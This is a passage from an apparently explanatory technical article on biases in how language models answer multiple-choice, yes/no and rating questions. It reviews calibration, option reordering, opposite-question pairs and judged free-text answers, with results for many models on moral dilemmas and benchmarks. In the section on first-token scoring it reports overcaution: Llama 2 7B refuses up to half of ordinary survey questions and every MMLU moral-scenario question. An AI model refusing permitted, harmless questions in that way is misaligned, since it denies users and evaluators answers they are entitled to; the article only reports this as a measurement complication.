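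The correction divides later probabilities by these values, as PriDe does. If the model rates a real review 60% positive, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "Positive" a probability of 48%, so the classification changes to negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs, and the full-sized GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics without examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%.

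Calibrating with a content-free input takes only a few extra queries for a whole dataset, and it works for words such as "Yes" and "Positive", which PriDe can't reorder. But the result depends on which input is chosen. In one test on film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.4% with "the man."

An input that looks empty may also have a correct answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to say that they fit together because the texts match. The evaluator would record this reasonable answer as a bias and subtract it from every other result. Opinion questions have the same problem. A model may answer "No" to "Do you approve of N/A?" because the question gives it nothing to approve of.

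Bhatt and Ivanova tested contextual calibration on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Calibration raised accuracy on yes/no arithmetic questions by 11.8 points, but on the four parts of MMLU it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points and made the model's letter choices much less even. The instruction-tuned version lost less than two points on MMLU. The method is therefore risky for lettered questions, where reordering the options is an alternative.

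### Calibrating on a sample of real questions

*Batch Calibration* uses real questions instead of empty inputs. It averages each answer token's log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that mean from the token's log-probability on each question. Bhatt and Ivanova's RBCorr does the same with a separate calibration set in which each answer is correct equally often. They found that about 100 questions were enough.

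The balance matters because the mean contains content as well as bias. Suppose a model's bias shifts the log-odds of "Yes" by −1, and its knowledge adds 1 when "Yes" is correct and subtracts 1 when it isn't. In a balanced set the knowledge cancels, and the mean is −1, the same as the bias. If "No" is correct for 80% of the questions, the mean is −1.6, and subtracting it would leave a bias of +0.6 towards "Yes".

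For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, RBCorr almost eliminated the yes–no lean:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size of lean before | Size of lean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.6% | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Reading | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 87.0% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 72.5% | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The correction adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question, so it can't supply knowledge. The 29-point jump on the reading questions means the log-odds of "Yes" were already higher when "Yes" was correct, but usually not high enough to overcome the preference for "No". The instruction-tuned version, which was less biased, gained between 0 and 5.8 points. On MMLU, accuracy changed by less than a point in either version.

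On MMLU with four Llama 2 models, RBCorr reduced the spread of recall by 35% to 78% and PriDe by 41% to 76%. Each method did better on two of the models. The comparison used PriDe's published results and only one model family, so it doesn't show which method is better in general. RBCorr needs questions with known answers, whereas PriDe needs extra queries instead.

### Changing the options or the model

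Choi and colleagues, who pruned part of the output matrix to reduce letter preferences, also tested a change to the prompt. They added "I don't know" to the options, then took the most probable of the original options as the answer. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 52.3% to 60.7%, about twice the gain from pruning alone, and the two methods together reached 65.3%. Mistral 7B's accuracy, which pruning had hardly affected, rose from 67.4% to 69.8%.

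Adding an option needs no access to the model's internals. Using only written answers, Choi and colleagues found that an extra option raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 65.3% to 71.4%, though it slightly lowered the model's score on a revised version of MMLU. The option's wording can matter a great deal. When the extra option was "I know the answer", Mistral's accuracy on the revised MMLU fell from 46.4% to 9.7%.

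Neither change measures the letter preference, so an evaluator can't tell how much of it remains. On an opinion question, "I don't know" may also be the model's real position. Recording the next most probable option instead would then make an undecided model appear to have a preference.

Removing the letters is a more direct solution. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, this reduced accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, but with five examples it raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU and 4.0 points on CommonsenseQA. Removing the letters therefore doesn't inherently reduce accuracy, and base models in particular may need examples of the kind of answer the evaluator expects.

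Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with dashes, had the model write out the full answer, and matched it to the nearest option. To measure how much this format helps, they built a test of random words with randomly chosen correct options, so a model that doesn't exploit a pattern should score about 25%. They then put the correct answers in the examples in the same position as the correct answer in the question. With lettered options, gpt-oss-20b followed this pattern and scored 95.4% on average. With dashes and full answers, it scored 54.0%, and several other models dropped close to 25%. Having the model write the full answer made more difference than replacing the letters.

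The new format took only about 3% more computing time in one test, but some models lost accuracy on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 72.3%, while most models lost less than three points. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.0%, and the variance between positions hardly improved across all the models. Dashes also leave any preference for the first or last option in place, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge, so the evaluator still has to vary the order of the options.

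### Opinions, and models that return only text

Calibration on a sample of questions doesn't carry over to opinions. RBCorr needs a set in which each answer is correct equally often, and opinion questions have no correct answers. *Batch Calibration* doesn't use correct answers, but it sets the average over the batch to zero. Suppose a model would disapprove of 80% of the acts in a questionnaire even without a preference for "No". The correction would treat much of that disapproval as token bias and move the model's answers towards approving of half the acts, removing the finding along with any real bias.

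Reordering doesn't have this problem, because within every question it puts each option under each letter equally often, whether the model favors most of the options or none of them. The evaluator also needs a way to measure a correction's success without an answer key, which rules out the spread of recall. One way is to count how often answers change with the order, as Ok and colleagues do. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes another such measure, computed over all possible orders, and a way of storing intermediate results so that a majority vote over these orders takes less computation.

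The other obstacle is that PriDe, contextual calibration and RBCorr all need token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't return. In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values with two defensible options per question, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) conclude that reordering is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns only text. Evaluators can also remove the labels in that case, but they have to combine this with reordering. With two options, reordering doubles the number of queries. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem.

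The simplest way to use written answers is to take a vote. *PageRecall*, whose system chose D too often, asked each question with its options in the original order, reversed and rotated, and took the majority answer. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the gain came from only two changed answers.

With two options and a temperature of 0, a vote often ends in a tie. The model in the worked example would write "A" in both arrangements, giving one vote to x and one to y.

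Sampling at a temperature of 1 can break the tie, but it requires more replies. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per query from gpt-3.5-turbo to approximate its probabilities. If the example model wrote "A" in 70 of 100 replies in one arrangement and 60 of 100 in the other, the estimate for x would again be 55%, but the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 48% to 63%, which includes 50%, or no preference. With 400 replies in each arrangement and the same shares, the interval would narrow to about 52% to 59%, enough to show that the model slightly prefers x.

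## Separating judgment from "yes" by asking opposite questions

Reordering the options works for letters but not for "yes", because the meaning of "yes" is fixed. An instruction such as "Answer 'yes' if you disapprove" would change the meaning, but a model might not follow it correctly, and its mistakes would look like a bias. Evaluators therefore usually reverse the question instead, so that "yes" means approval in one version and disapproval in the other.

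### The yes–no bias in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder used opposite questions in their study of moral decisions. Their dilemmas, many of them drawn from historic events, set a moral rule against the greater good. In a dilemma about a ransom, one question might ask whether to pay it and the other whether to refuse, so a consistent respondent would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Most of the models favoured "no", so their apparent decision reversed when the wording changed. Repeating each question hundreds of times didn't average the effect away.

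People answered the same questions, and Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reports that wording shifted their choices by about 12 percentage points on average, but not consistently towards "no". Each person answered only once, so this figure compares groups of people, whereas the figures for models compare a model with itself. The direction of the effect is therefore safer to compare between people and models than its size.

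Huang later expanded that paper into the larger study of moral dilemmas, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, and put question pairs in Cheung and colleagues' style to three newer models without reasoning. For seven of the twenty dilemmas, both questions came from the original study. For the others, Huang wrote one of the two. The table shows how often a model gave consistent answers, meaning one "yes" and one "no", on the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis:

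| Model | Prompt ends with "yes or no" | Prompt ends with "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 52% |

For the two Claude models in the first column, every inconsistent pair was two "no" answers. Random answers would be consistent half the time, so Luna's 54% is also poor. Most of Luna's inconsistent pairs were two "no" answers, which made up about 39% of all its pairs, compared with 7% for two "yes" answers.

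The yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues reported therefore persists in newer models and can be very large. But in Haiku 4.5 it depended mostly on the order of two words in the instruction, which a general reluctance to say "yes" wouldn't explain.

### Braun's result depends on the baseline

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also concluded that models favour "no", at least in English. Braun gave five models nine tasks based on legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid. Seven tasks were in English, with 3,394 items in total, one was in German and one in Polish. Each item came in several wordings, including these three:

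```
Neutral:   What kind of clause is this? "Valid" or "Void"
Agree:     Do you agree that this clause is valid? "Yes" or "No"
Disagree:  Do you disagree that this clause is valid? "Yes" or "No"
```

Option A, "Valid" in this example, corresponds to "yes" in the "agree" question and to "no" in the "disagree" question. In a plain yes/no version, such as "Is this clause valid?", "yes" also meant option A. Acquiescent models would say "yes" more often to both the "agree" and "disagree" questions. Braun found more "no" answers to both for four of the five models, and concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

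This conclusion depends on what Braun counted as an increase. In every condition, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose option B in the neutral prompt. That comparison makes sense for the "agree" question, where "no" means B, but not for the "disagree" question, where "no" means A.

In the neutral prompt, Gemma 2 27B chose A 2,985 times and B 409 times. It answered "no" to 1,605 "disagree" questions. Braun compares those answers with the B count and records a rise of 292%, but a "no" to a "disagree" question stands for option A. Compared with the A count, "no" became 46% less common. Switching the baseline from B to A also turns a rise into a fall for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, "no" falls against both baselines.

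Comparing the two opposite questions with each other avoids the need for a neutral baseline. Braun doesn't report this comparison, but the published counts contain everything it requires. The following table is a recalculation from the English counts. It shows how often each model chose option A, and the yes–no lean over the two opposite questions:

| Model | Neutral | "Agree" | "Disagree" | Yes–no lean |
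|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

A model with no bias towards "yes" or "no" would choose A equally often in both opposite questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A more often when "yes" meant A, so it is biased towards "yes". Three other models show the same pattern, and GPT-4o has almost no bias. In the Polish counts, all five models are biased towards "yes", with values from +0.07 to +0.62. In the German counts, the values range from −0.15 to +0.34.

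The two calculations disagree because every model chose A more often in the neutral prompt than in either opposite question. The neutral prompt always listed A first, so a preference for the first option would have raised A's share. On one set of contract questions, Mistral wrongly chose A in the neutral prompt for 48% of the items. Part of the apparent rise in "no" may therefore come from bias in the baseline.

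The recalculation doesn't prove that these models prefer "yes" either, because some of them may have misunderstood "disagree". Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions, so with the same judgments and no preference for "yes", it should have answered "yes" to 33% of the "disagree" questions. It answered "yes" to 59% of them. Reading "disagree" as "agree" about three quarters of the time would produce that result without any preference for "yes".

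Random misreading can't explain Llama 3.3 70B's result in the same way. The model answered "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions. If it had misread questions at random, the second figure would have been between 38% and 62%. To reach 92%, it would have had to misread mainly the items on which it agreed. Mistral's result is hard to explain for the same reason, though the effect is smaller. Braun used only one prompt per wording, so we can't tell whether a clearer opposite than "disagree" would have changed the result.

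Braun's counts are therefore weak evidence for a general preference for "no". They don't undermine the evidence from moral questions, where researchers directly compared answers to opposite questions.

### Ratings as a second measure of stance

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the twenty dilemmas, nineteen of which were taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Running the models with different reasoning settings gave the 23 configurations. Huang first asked each model for ratings, such as how morally acceptable the action was from 0 to 10, to compare with its yes/no answers.

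A rating could also reflect a preference for certain numbers. Huang therefore used 24 versions of the rating question, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and which end of the scale meant approval. Half asked about the action and half about the alternative. The stance is the action's rating minus the alternative's. If a model rates paying the ransom at 8 out of 10 and refusing at 3, its stance is 0.8 − 0.3, or +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

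These ratings were fairly consistent. The standard deviation of a model's stance across versions was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, while its stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 points on the 2-point scale. In the median configuration, random differences between repetitions of the same version made up only about 10% of the variation, so asking one version many times would have missed most of the uncertainty.

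Consistency alone doesn't show that ratings mean anything, because a model that always answers "5" would be perfectly consistent without making any judgment. Huang separately tested Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model. Without reasoning, its ratings varied by only 0.20 across versions, but it rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle of the scale.

Ratings can also reveal real disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash gave a dilemma about Rwanda a stance of +0.99, while the average across the leading models was −0.67. It reversed its numbers when Huang reversed the scale, so it wasn't just choosing high numbers. Its written reasons also supported the same view.

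Once Huang averaged the yes/no answers over opposite questions, they agreed well with the ratings. Across the 18 dilemmas, the correlation between the two measures of stance was 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.92 for Luna, all without reasoning. Even when a model answers "no" nearly every time, its answers can therefore show which acts it rates as more acceptable, because the few exceptions aren't random.

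### Separating the word from its position

In a prompt that ends with "yes or no", the word "no" is also the last option. Huang separated the two by combining both questions with both orders:

```
Do you APPROVE [action]?  ... yes or no
Do you OPPOSE [action]?   ... yes or no
Do you APPROVE [action]?  ... no or yes
Do you OPPOSE [action]?   ... no or yes
```

Averaging the results for "approve" and "oppose" cancels the model's stance and leaves its lean toward "yes" or "no" for each word order. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the lean was −0.91 with "yes or no" and, calculated from the published components, −0.48 with "no or yes". The average of the two, −0.70, is the part that doesn't depend on order. Half the difference, −0.21, is the part that does, and together they add up to the original −0.91. The negative sign of the order-dependent part shows a preference for the word that comes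 last.

The table gives the same calculation for other models without reasoning. The last column follows from the two parts:

| Model | Lean with "yes or no" | Word part | Position part | Lean with "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
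| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have almost no lean toward either answer when the prompt ends with "no or yes", because a preference for "no" and a preference for the last word cancel out. An evaluator who used only that order might conclude that these models are unbiased. The cancellation is useful for estimating the average, but it may fail when the prompt changes.

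The preference for the last word is also the opposite of what survey researchers usually find in written questionnaires, where people tend to favour the first option. This is another reason not to explain the models' bias by analogy with human respondents.

The split for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain than it looks in the table, because the missing answers weren't spread evenly. Huang could read 98% of its answers to "oppose" questions that ended with "yes or no", but only 56% of those that ended with "no or yes". If the model was more likely to give a readable answer for one verdict than for the other, both parts of the split would be wrong by an unknown amount. The large lean with "yes or no" is less affected by this problem.

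### Separating affirmation from the word

The word part in the table above still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the verdict it expresses, because "yes" affirms the proposition in both questions.

To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. One prompt might tell the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another might swap the meanings. Combining the two questions with the two label assignments and the two label orders gives eight prompts. Each letter means "yes" in half of them and comes first in half, and affirming means approval in half. The share of affirming answers minus the share of rejecting answers therefore measures verdict attachment separately from letter preference, position preference and stance.

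For Luna without reasoning, the result with "A" and "B" was +0.42. It chose the letter that meant "yes" in about 57% of cases when the question asked if it approved and in about 85% when the question asked if it opposed, an average of 71%. The results for models without reasoning were:

| Model | Word part with yes/no | Verdict attachment, A/B | Verdict attachment, 1/2 | Verdict attachment, +/− |
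|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.11 | +0.26 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 | +0.04 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 | +0.04 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 favour the word "no" but don't seem to reject propositions in general. Luna, by contrast, has almost no lean in the yes/no format but a strong tendency to affirm with every pair of labels. Huang tested Luna with five label pairs at three reasoning settings, and all fifteen results were positive, from +0.16 to +0.42.

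A balanced pair of yes/no questions can't detect a tendency like Luna's if a preference for "no" cancels it. If a model affirms equally often in both formats, that preference would have to be −0.03 − 0.42 = −0.45. This assumption may not hold, because even a change of labels can matter. In the table, Sonnet 5 had a verdict attachment of about +0.25 with letters and digits but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

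Some direct evidence also counts against the result of the subtraction. Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels and again swapped their meanings, so that the word for "yes" stood for a negative answer half the time. Luna's verdict attachment was +0.36, but its preference between the two words was only +0.02. With "I do" and "I do not", it preferred "I do" by 0.29. Neither test shows a strong preference for a negative word. But the instructions in these tests are unnatural, and Luna may react differently to the English word "no" in an ordinary question.

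Verdict attachment in this design also includes attraction to the named term, since affirming always selects the attitude that the question mentions.

### How much depends on the opposite question

Swapping "approve" for "oppose" changes only one word, so the two prompts stay almost identical. Cheung and colleagues instead asked about two opposite courses of action. Huang repeated the yes/no and label experiments with questions reworded in that way, using Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Luna without reasoning.

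Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits and from +0.39 to +0.13 with signs. None of the three new values was clearly different from zero. A preference for "no" also appeared in the yes/no format, where the word part fell from −0.03 to −0.29.

Random variation is an unlikely explanation. Some prompts were identical in both experiments, and although Luna gave the same answer to only 86% of them when Huang repeated them, its average stance moved by just 0.001. The reworded questions must have affected the model differently. Perhaps a model can affirm both approval and opposition because the same act has aspects that merit each, whereas it can't recommend two opposite courses of action. In that case, part of the +0.42 would be ambivalence rather than bias.

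The reworded questions strengthened the preference for "no" in both Claude models. The word part went from −0.40 to −0.58 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.70 to −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5. Both models favour "no" with both kinds of question, so the direction of their bias is well established, but its size depends on how the questions are worded.

The first version of the study used yes/no questions and neutral labels on seven configurations of five models (Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models). Huang found almost no verdict attachment in any of them and drew the narrower conclusion that the bias followed the printed word and its position. The later data largely confirm this for the same configurations. The generalisation to leading models as a group failed because the first sample didn't include Luna, GPT-5.4 mini or Sonnet 5. The claim that only Claude models had a substantial yes–no bias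 has a similar weakness, since GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "yes" once it used some reasoning.

### What reasoning changes

If a token preference matters most when a model is undecided, reasoning before the answer should reduce its effect. Huang's results mostly support this for Claude models. The table shows the lean with "yes or no" at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, along with the typical amount of reasoning at the highest setting:

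| Model | Lean without reasoning | Lean with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 | 443 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 | 611 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 | 181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 570 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.11 | 226 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 lost most of their lean, but Haiku 4.5 kept more than half of it despite longer reasoning. In Sonnet 4.6, only the position part nearly disappeared, going from −0.13 to −0.02. The word part was −0.15 without reasoning and −0.16 with it, or −0.11 under a more lenient rule for reading the answers. Huang collected the data for the highest setting about two weeks later than the rest, so a change in the service could also have contributed.

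Reasoning can also create a lean. GPT-5.4 mini's lean rose clearly from +0.01 to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high setting. An evaluator can't assume that turning on reasoning will prevent a lean on yes/no questions.

Luna's result is weak evidence about reasoning, because even at the high setting the model used no reasoning tokens on 62% of the yes/no questions. It reasoned on about 80% of the questions with "A" and "B", where its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.23. The two formats therefore differed in how much Luna reasoned as well as in their labels, which is another reason they are hard to compare.

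The fitted values suggest that reasoning reduced the lean by making answers depend much more strongly on the stance relative to the word's pull. In Haiku 4.5, m for the word (the size of its pull on the stance scale) went from −0.42 to −0.17, and s (how gradually answers change with stance) fell from 0.38 to 0.14. The pull in log-odds, which is m divided by s, hardly changed (−1.1 without reasoning and −1.2 with it). With reasoning, the word could reverse an answer only if the stance was within 0.17 of zero, compared with 0.42 without it.

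By this account, reasoning made fewer dilemmas close calls for Haiku without weakening its pull towards "no", which would explain why a lean remains after a long chain of reasoning. In Sonnet 4.5, the pull seems to have weakened, with m/s going from −2.2 to −0.7. But its m without reasoning could lie anywhere from −2.2 to −0.7, so only its direction is reliable.

The fitted values don't always predict better than a simple average. When Huang tested the predictions for Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas, the fit predicted a position part of −0.37, but the measured value was −0.32. The average from the old dilemmas, −0.33, was closer.

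### What the method assumes

A model that is neutral about an act could sincerely answer "no" to both opposite questions. Huang's neutral labels partly test this explanation, because such a model should also reject both propositions when it answers with letters. Sonnet 4.5's average with "A" and "B" was instead slightly on the affirming side, so neutrality is a poor explanation for its −0.70 with "yes" and "no". However, the letter results for Sonnet 4.5 cover only 11 dilemmas because many answers were unreadable.

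The main statistical limit is the number of dilemmas, which restricts the precision of the averages however many calls each dilemma received. Huang excluded two of the twenty from the main analysis because several models refused to answer them, leaving 18. In a simulation based on the study's own data, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so 90% of the time on average, and only 63% in the worst case. This problem doesn't cast doubt on the large effects, but values close to zero are less certain than their intervals suggest.

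All the dilemmas also involve a real conflict between a rule and a good outcome, and a model's lean can change with the subject. Most of the dilemmas come from published studies, so the models' training data may have included them and people's answers to them. That could affect the models' stance, but it wouldn't explain why the stance seems to change with the order of "yes" and "no".

How a prompt reaches the model also matters. Developers' command-line tools add their own instructions to each prompt, even at minimal settings. Huang compared responses collected earlier through such tools with responses collected directly. Haiku's lean differed by 0.23 between the two sets, while GPT-5.5's was almost the same. Because the sets were collected at different times, the tools may not be the only cause.

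An evaluator who needs a model to choose between two sides can avoid "yes" and "no" by listing the two courses of action as options. In the first version of the study, this format had a bias below 0.1 in every model. The evaluator can also swap the options' letters and order, which is still necessary because Oh and Demberg found distortions in earlier studies of models' moral judgments.

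## Reading the written answer instead of the token

When an evaluator lists two courses of action as options, the model no longer has to answer "yes" or "no", but it still has to output a letter. The evaluator can instead let the model state its decision in its own words and have a person or a second model (the judge) record which side the reply takes. The tested model then has no answer token to favour, and the evaluator assesses the reply a user would read.

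### When the first token and the reply disagree

First-token scoring compares the probabilities of the permitted letters at the start of the reply, even if the model is about to write something else. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 as its first token, "C" 0.02, "A" 0.01, and "B" and "D" 0.005 each. After renormalising, "C" has 50% and "A" has 25%, so the evaluator records "C". But the model will probably begin with "Sure! Here's my response:", and the letter it writes next could easily be "A", because it depends on those words as well as on the question.

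*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a survey question about how much the model worried about being the victim of a terrorist attack. The first-token probabilities favoured "C. Worry a lot", but the model began its written reply with "Sure!" and chose "A. Worry a little".

They compared the two readings on 414 Pew Research Center opinion questions, using six instruction-tuned models and ten option orders per question. The readings disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

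Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smaller Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the questions. When a reply begins with "I cannot", the answer letters still have some small probability, and first-token scoring uses those probabilities to record an opinion that the reply doesn't contain.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six, but didn't eliminate it. Showing them a sample question with the line "Answer: C" often made it worse. With that sample, first-token scoring recorded "C" for about 85% of the larger Llama 2 model's answers, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

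*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same group, tested whether first-token scoring or written answers hold up better when the prompt changes. The group introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options in MMLU questions, then measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. With the options reordered, the entropy for Gemma 7B was 0.87 with first-token scoring and 0.56 with written answers. For Llama 2 7B, it was 1.04 and 0.68. Written answers from these two models also showed less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

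The advantage disappeared in Mistral 7B, whose first token disagreed with its written answer on only 10.2% of questions. Its entropy was 0.52 with both methods. Much of what earlier studies measured as selection bias in chat models may therefore have come from reading a first token that didn't match the written answer. Written answers can still be biased, since an entropy of 0.52 means that the order of the options changed many of them.

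Refusals also complicate these results, because a model that refuses every version of a question is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, so its written answers had a selection bias of zero on that subject.

The models in both papers are now outdated, but the mismatch can still occur. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a short note and a multiple-choice question about a longer text. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer the question correctly from the note alone:

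```
[note]
[question with options A to D]
[instruction to answer with a letter from A to D]
[request to forecast how many of the 100 readers will be right,
 choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90]
```

On one such prompt, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Its full reply was "A", which answered the quoted question, followed by "50" on the next line. Renormalising over the five numbers still produced a normal-looking distribution.

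As forecasts, these scores were no better than guessing. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, a correctly answered question had a higher forecast than an incorrectly answered one 49% of the time. Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next. This raised the figure to 62%.

They recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before renormalising. If the total is below one half, the model will usually write something else. A low total is a warning, but the scores may still be useful. In another test, the words "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability of less than one in ten million, yet the ratio of their probabilities still predicted well whether the model's answers to trivia questions were correct.

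The first token may reveal little about the answer, even when it is predictable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token an average probability of 99.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it solved the problem.

First-token scoring remains in use because extracting answers from written replies is also error-prone. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses it for multiple-choice questions on the grounds that formatting, capital letters and long replies easily cause errors in extraction. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that simple text matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of their test replies, while a model trained on labelled examples identified it in 99%.

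### Free-text decisions in moral dilemmas

Huang tested written answers on the same dilemmas as the yes/no questions and ratings. The model read the story and the two possible courses of action, then stated what it would do. The prompt contained no rating scale, letters or answer words. A judge model recorded which course the model chose or that it made no clear commitment, and recorded refusals separately.

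The test produced 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. Two judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a decision, and in the 22,471 cases where both judges found one, they never recorded opposite decisions.

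The judges' agreement shows that the replies were clear, but not that they reflected the model's stance. The comparison with the ratings is better evidence that they did. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, and the same median correlation with the yes/no answers after those were averaged over opposite questions.

Three different methods therefore rank the dilemmas similarly. A correlation doesn't show that the methods also agree on the level of support, because it would be the same if a model's written decisions favoured the moral rule more than its ratings did by a constant amount.

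The two missing configurations are both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had one of the strongest leans towards "no". But the result includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaned even more strongly that way, so reading the free-text answer has worked in at least one difficult case.

### Reading the same reply twice

The free-text test changed the prompt and the way of reading the answer at the same time. Huang and colleagues separated the two in their October 2026 study by reading the same replies in two ways. They used 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages: English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French.

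Its 105 stories include 85 from a published set that people had rated for wrongness. Korean and French used 45 of the stories. The researchers varied how they asked the question and how the model had to answer:

| Form of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Was what Finn did wrong?" |
| Two alternatives | "Was what Finn did wrong or right?" |
| With "or not" | "Was what Finn did wrong, or not?" |
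| Negative | "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" |

The model's answers took four forms: a free-form sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word such as "wrong", a sentence starting with "yes" or "no", or a letter that stood for a whole proposition. Not every question form was used with every answer form.

For sentences that began with "yes" or "no", a fixed rule used only the first word and counted "yes" as affirming the term in the question. Claude Sonnet 5 separately judged what the whole sentence asserted. Both methods were applied to the same text, so any difference between their results had to come from the method.

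The researchers then compared profiles. A profile is the list of one model's scores for all the stories in one language, so eight models and six languages give 48 profiles. These are the results for replies that began with "yes" or "no":

| Comparison of first word and whole sentence | Plain questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between profiles | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Typical difference in a story's score (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
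| Replies on which the readings conflict | 3.3% | 31.3% |

For plain questions, reading the whole sentence changes almost nothing. The preference for "no" remains, but averaging over opposite questions removes most of its effect on how the stories rank. For negative questions, the first word is a poor guide to the model's judgment.

The sentences remained reliable. After negative questions, their profiles had a median correlation of 0.94 with those from free sentences, which didn't have to begin with "yes" or "no". The correlation between first-word scores and people's wrongness ratings fell from 0.60 for plain questions to 0.25 for negative ones, while the correlation for free sentences stayed at 0.63.

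Where the two readings conflicted after a negative question, stronger judges agreed with the sentence reading 93% to 96% of the time. After a plain question, they agreed with it only about half the time, so part of the 3.3% comes from the original judge's errors.

Letters that stood for whole propositions also worked well after negative questions, where their profiles had a median correlation of 0.95 with those from plain questions. An evaluator who can't run a judge can therefore use statements such as "Z: I oppose what Elsa did" as options, provided that the order of the options and the wording of the question both vary.

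### Why "yes" can mean either side

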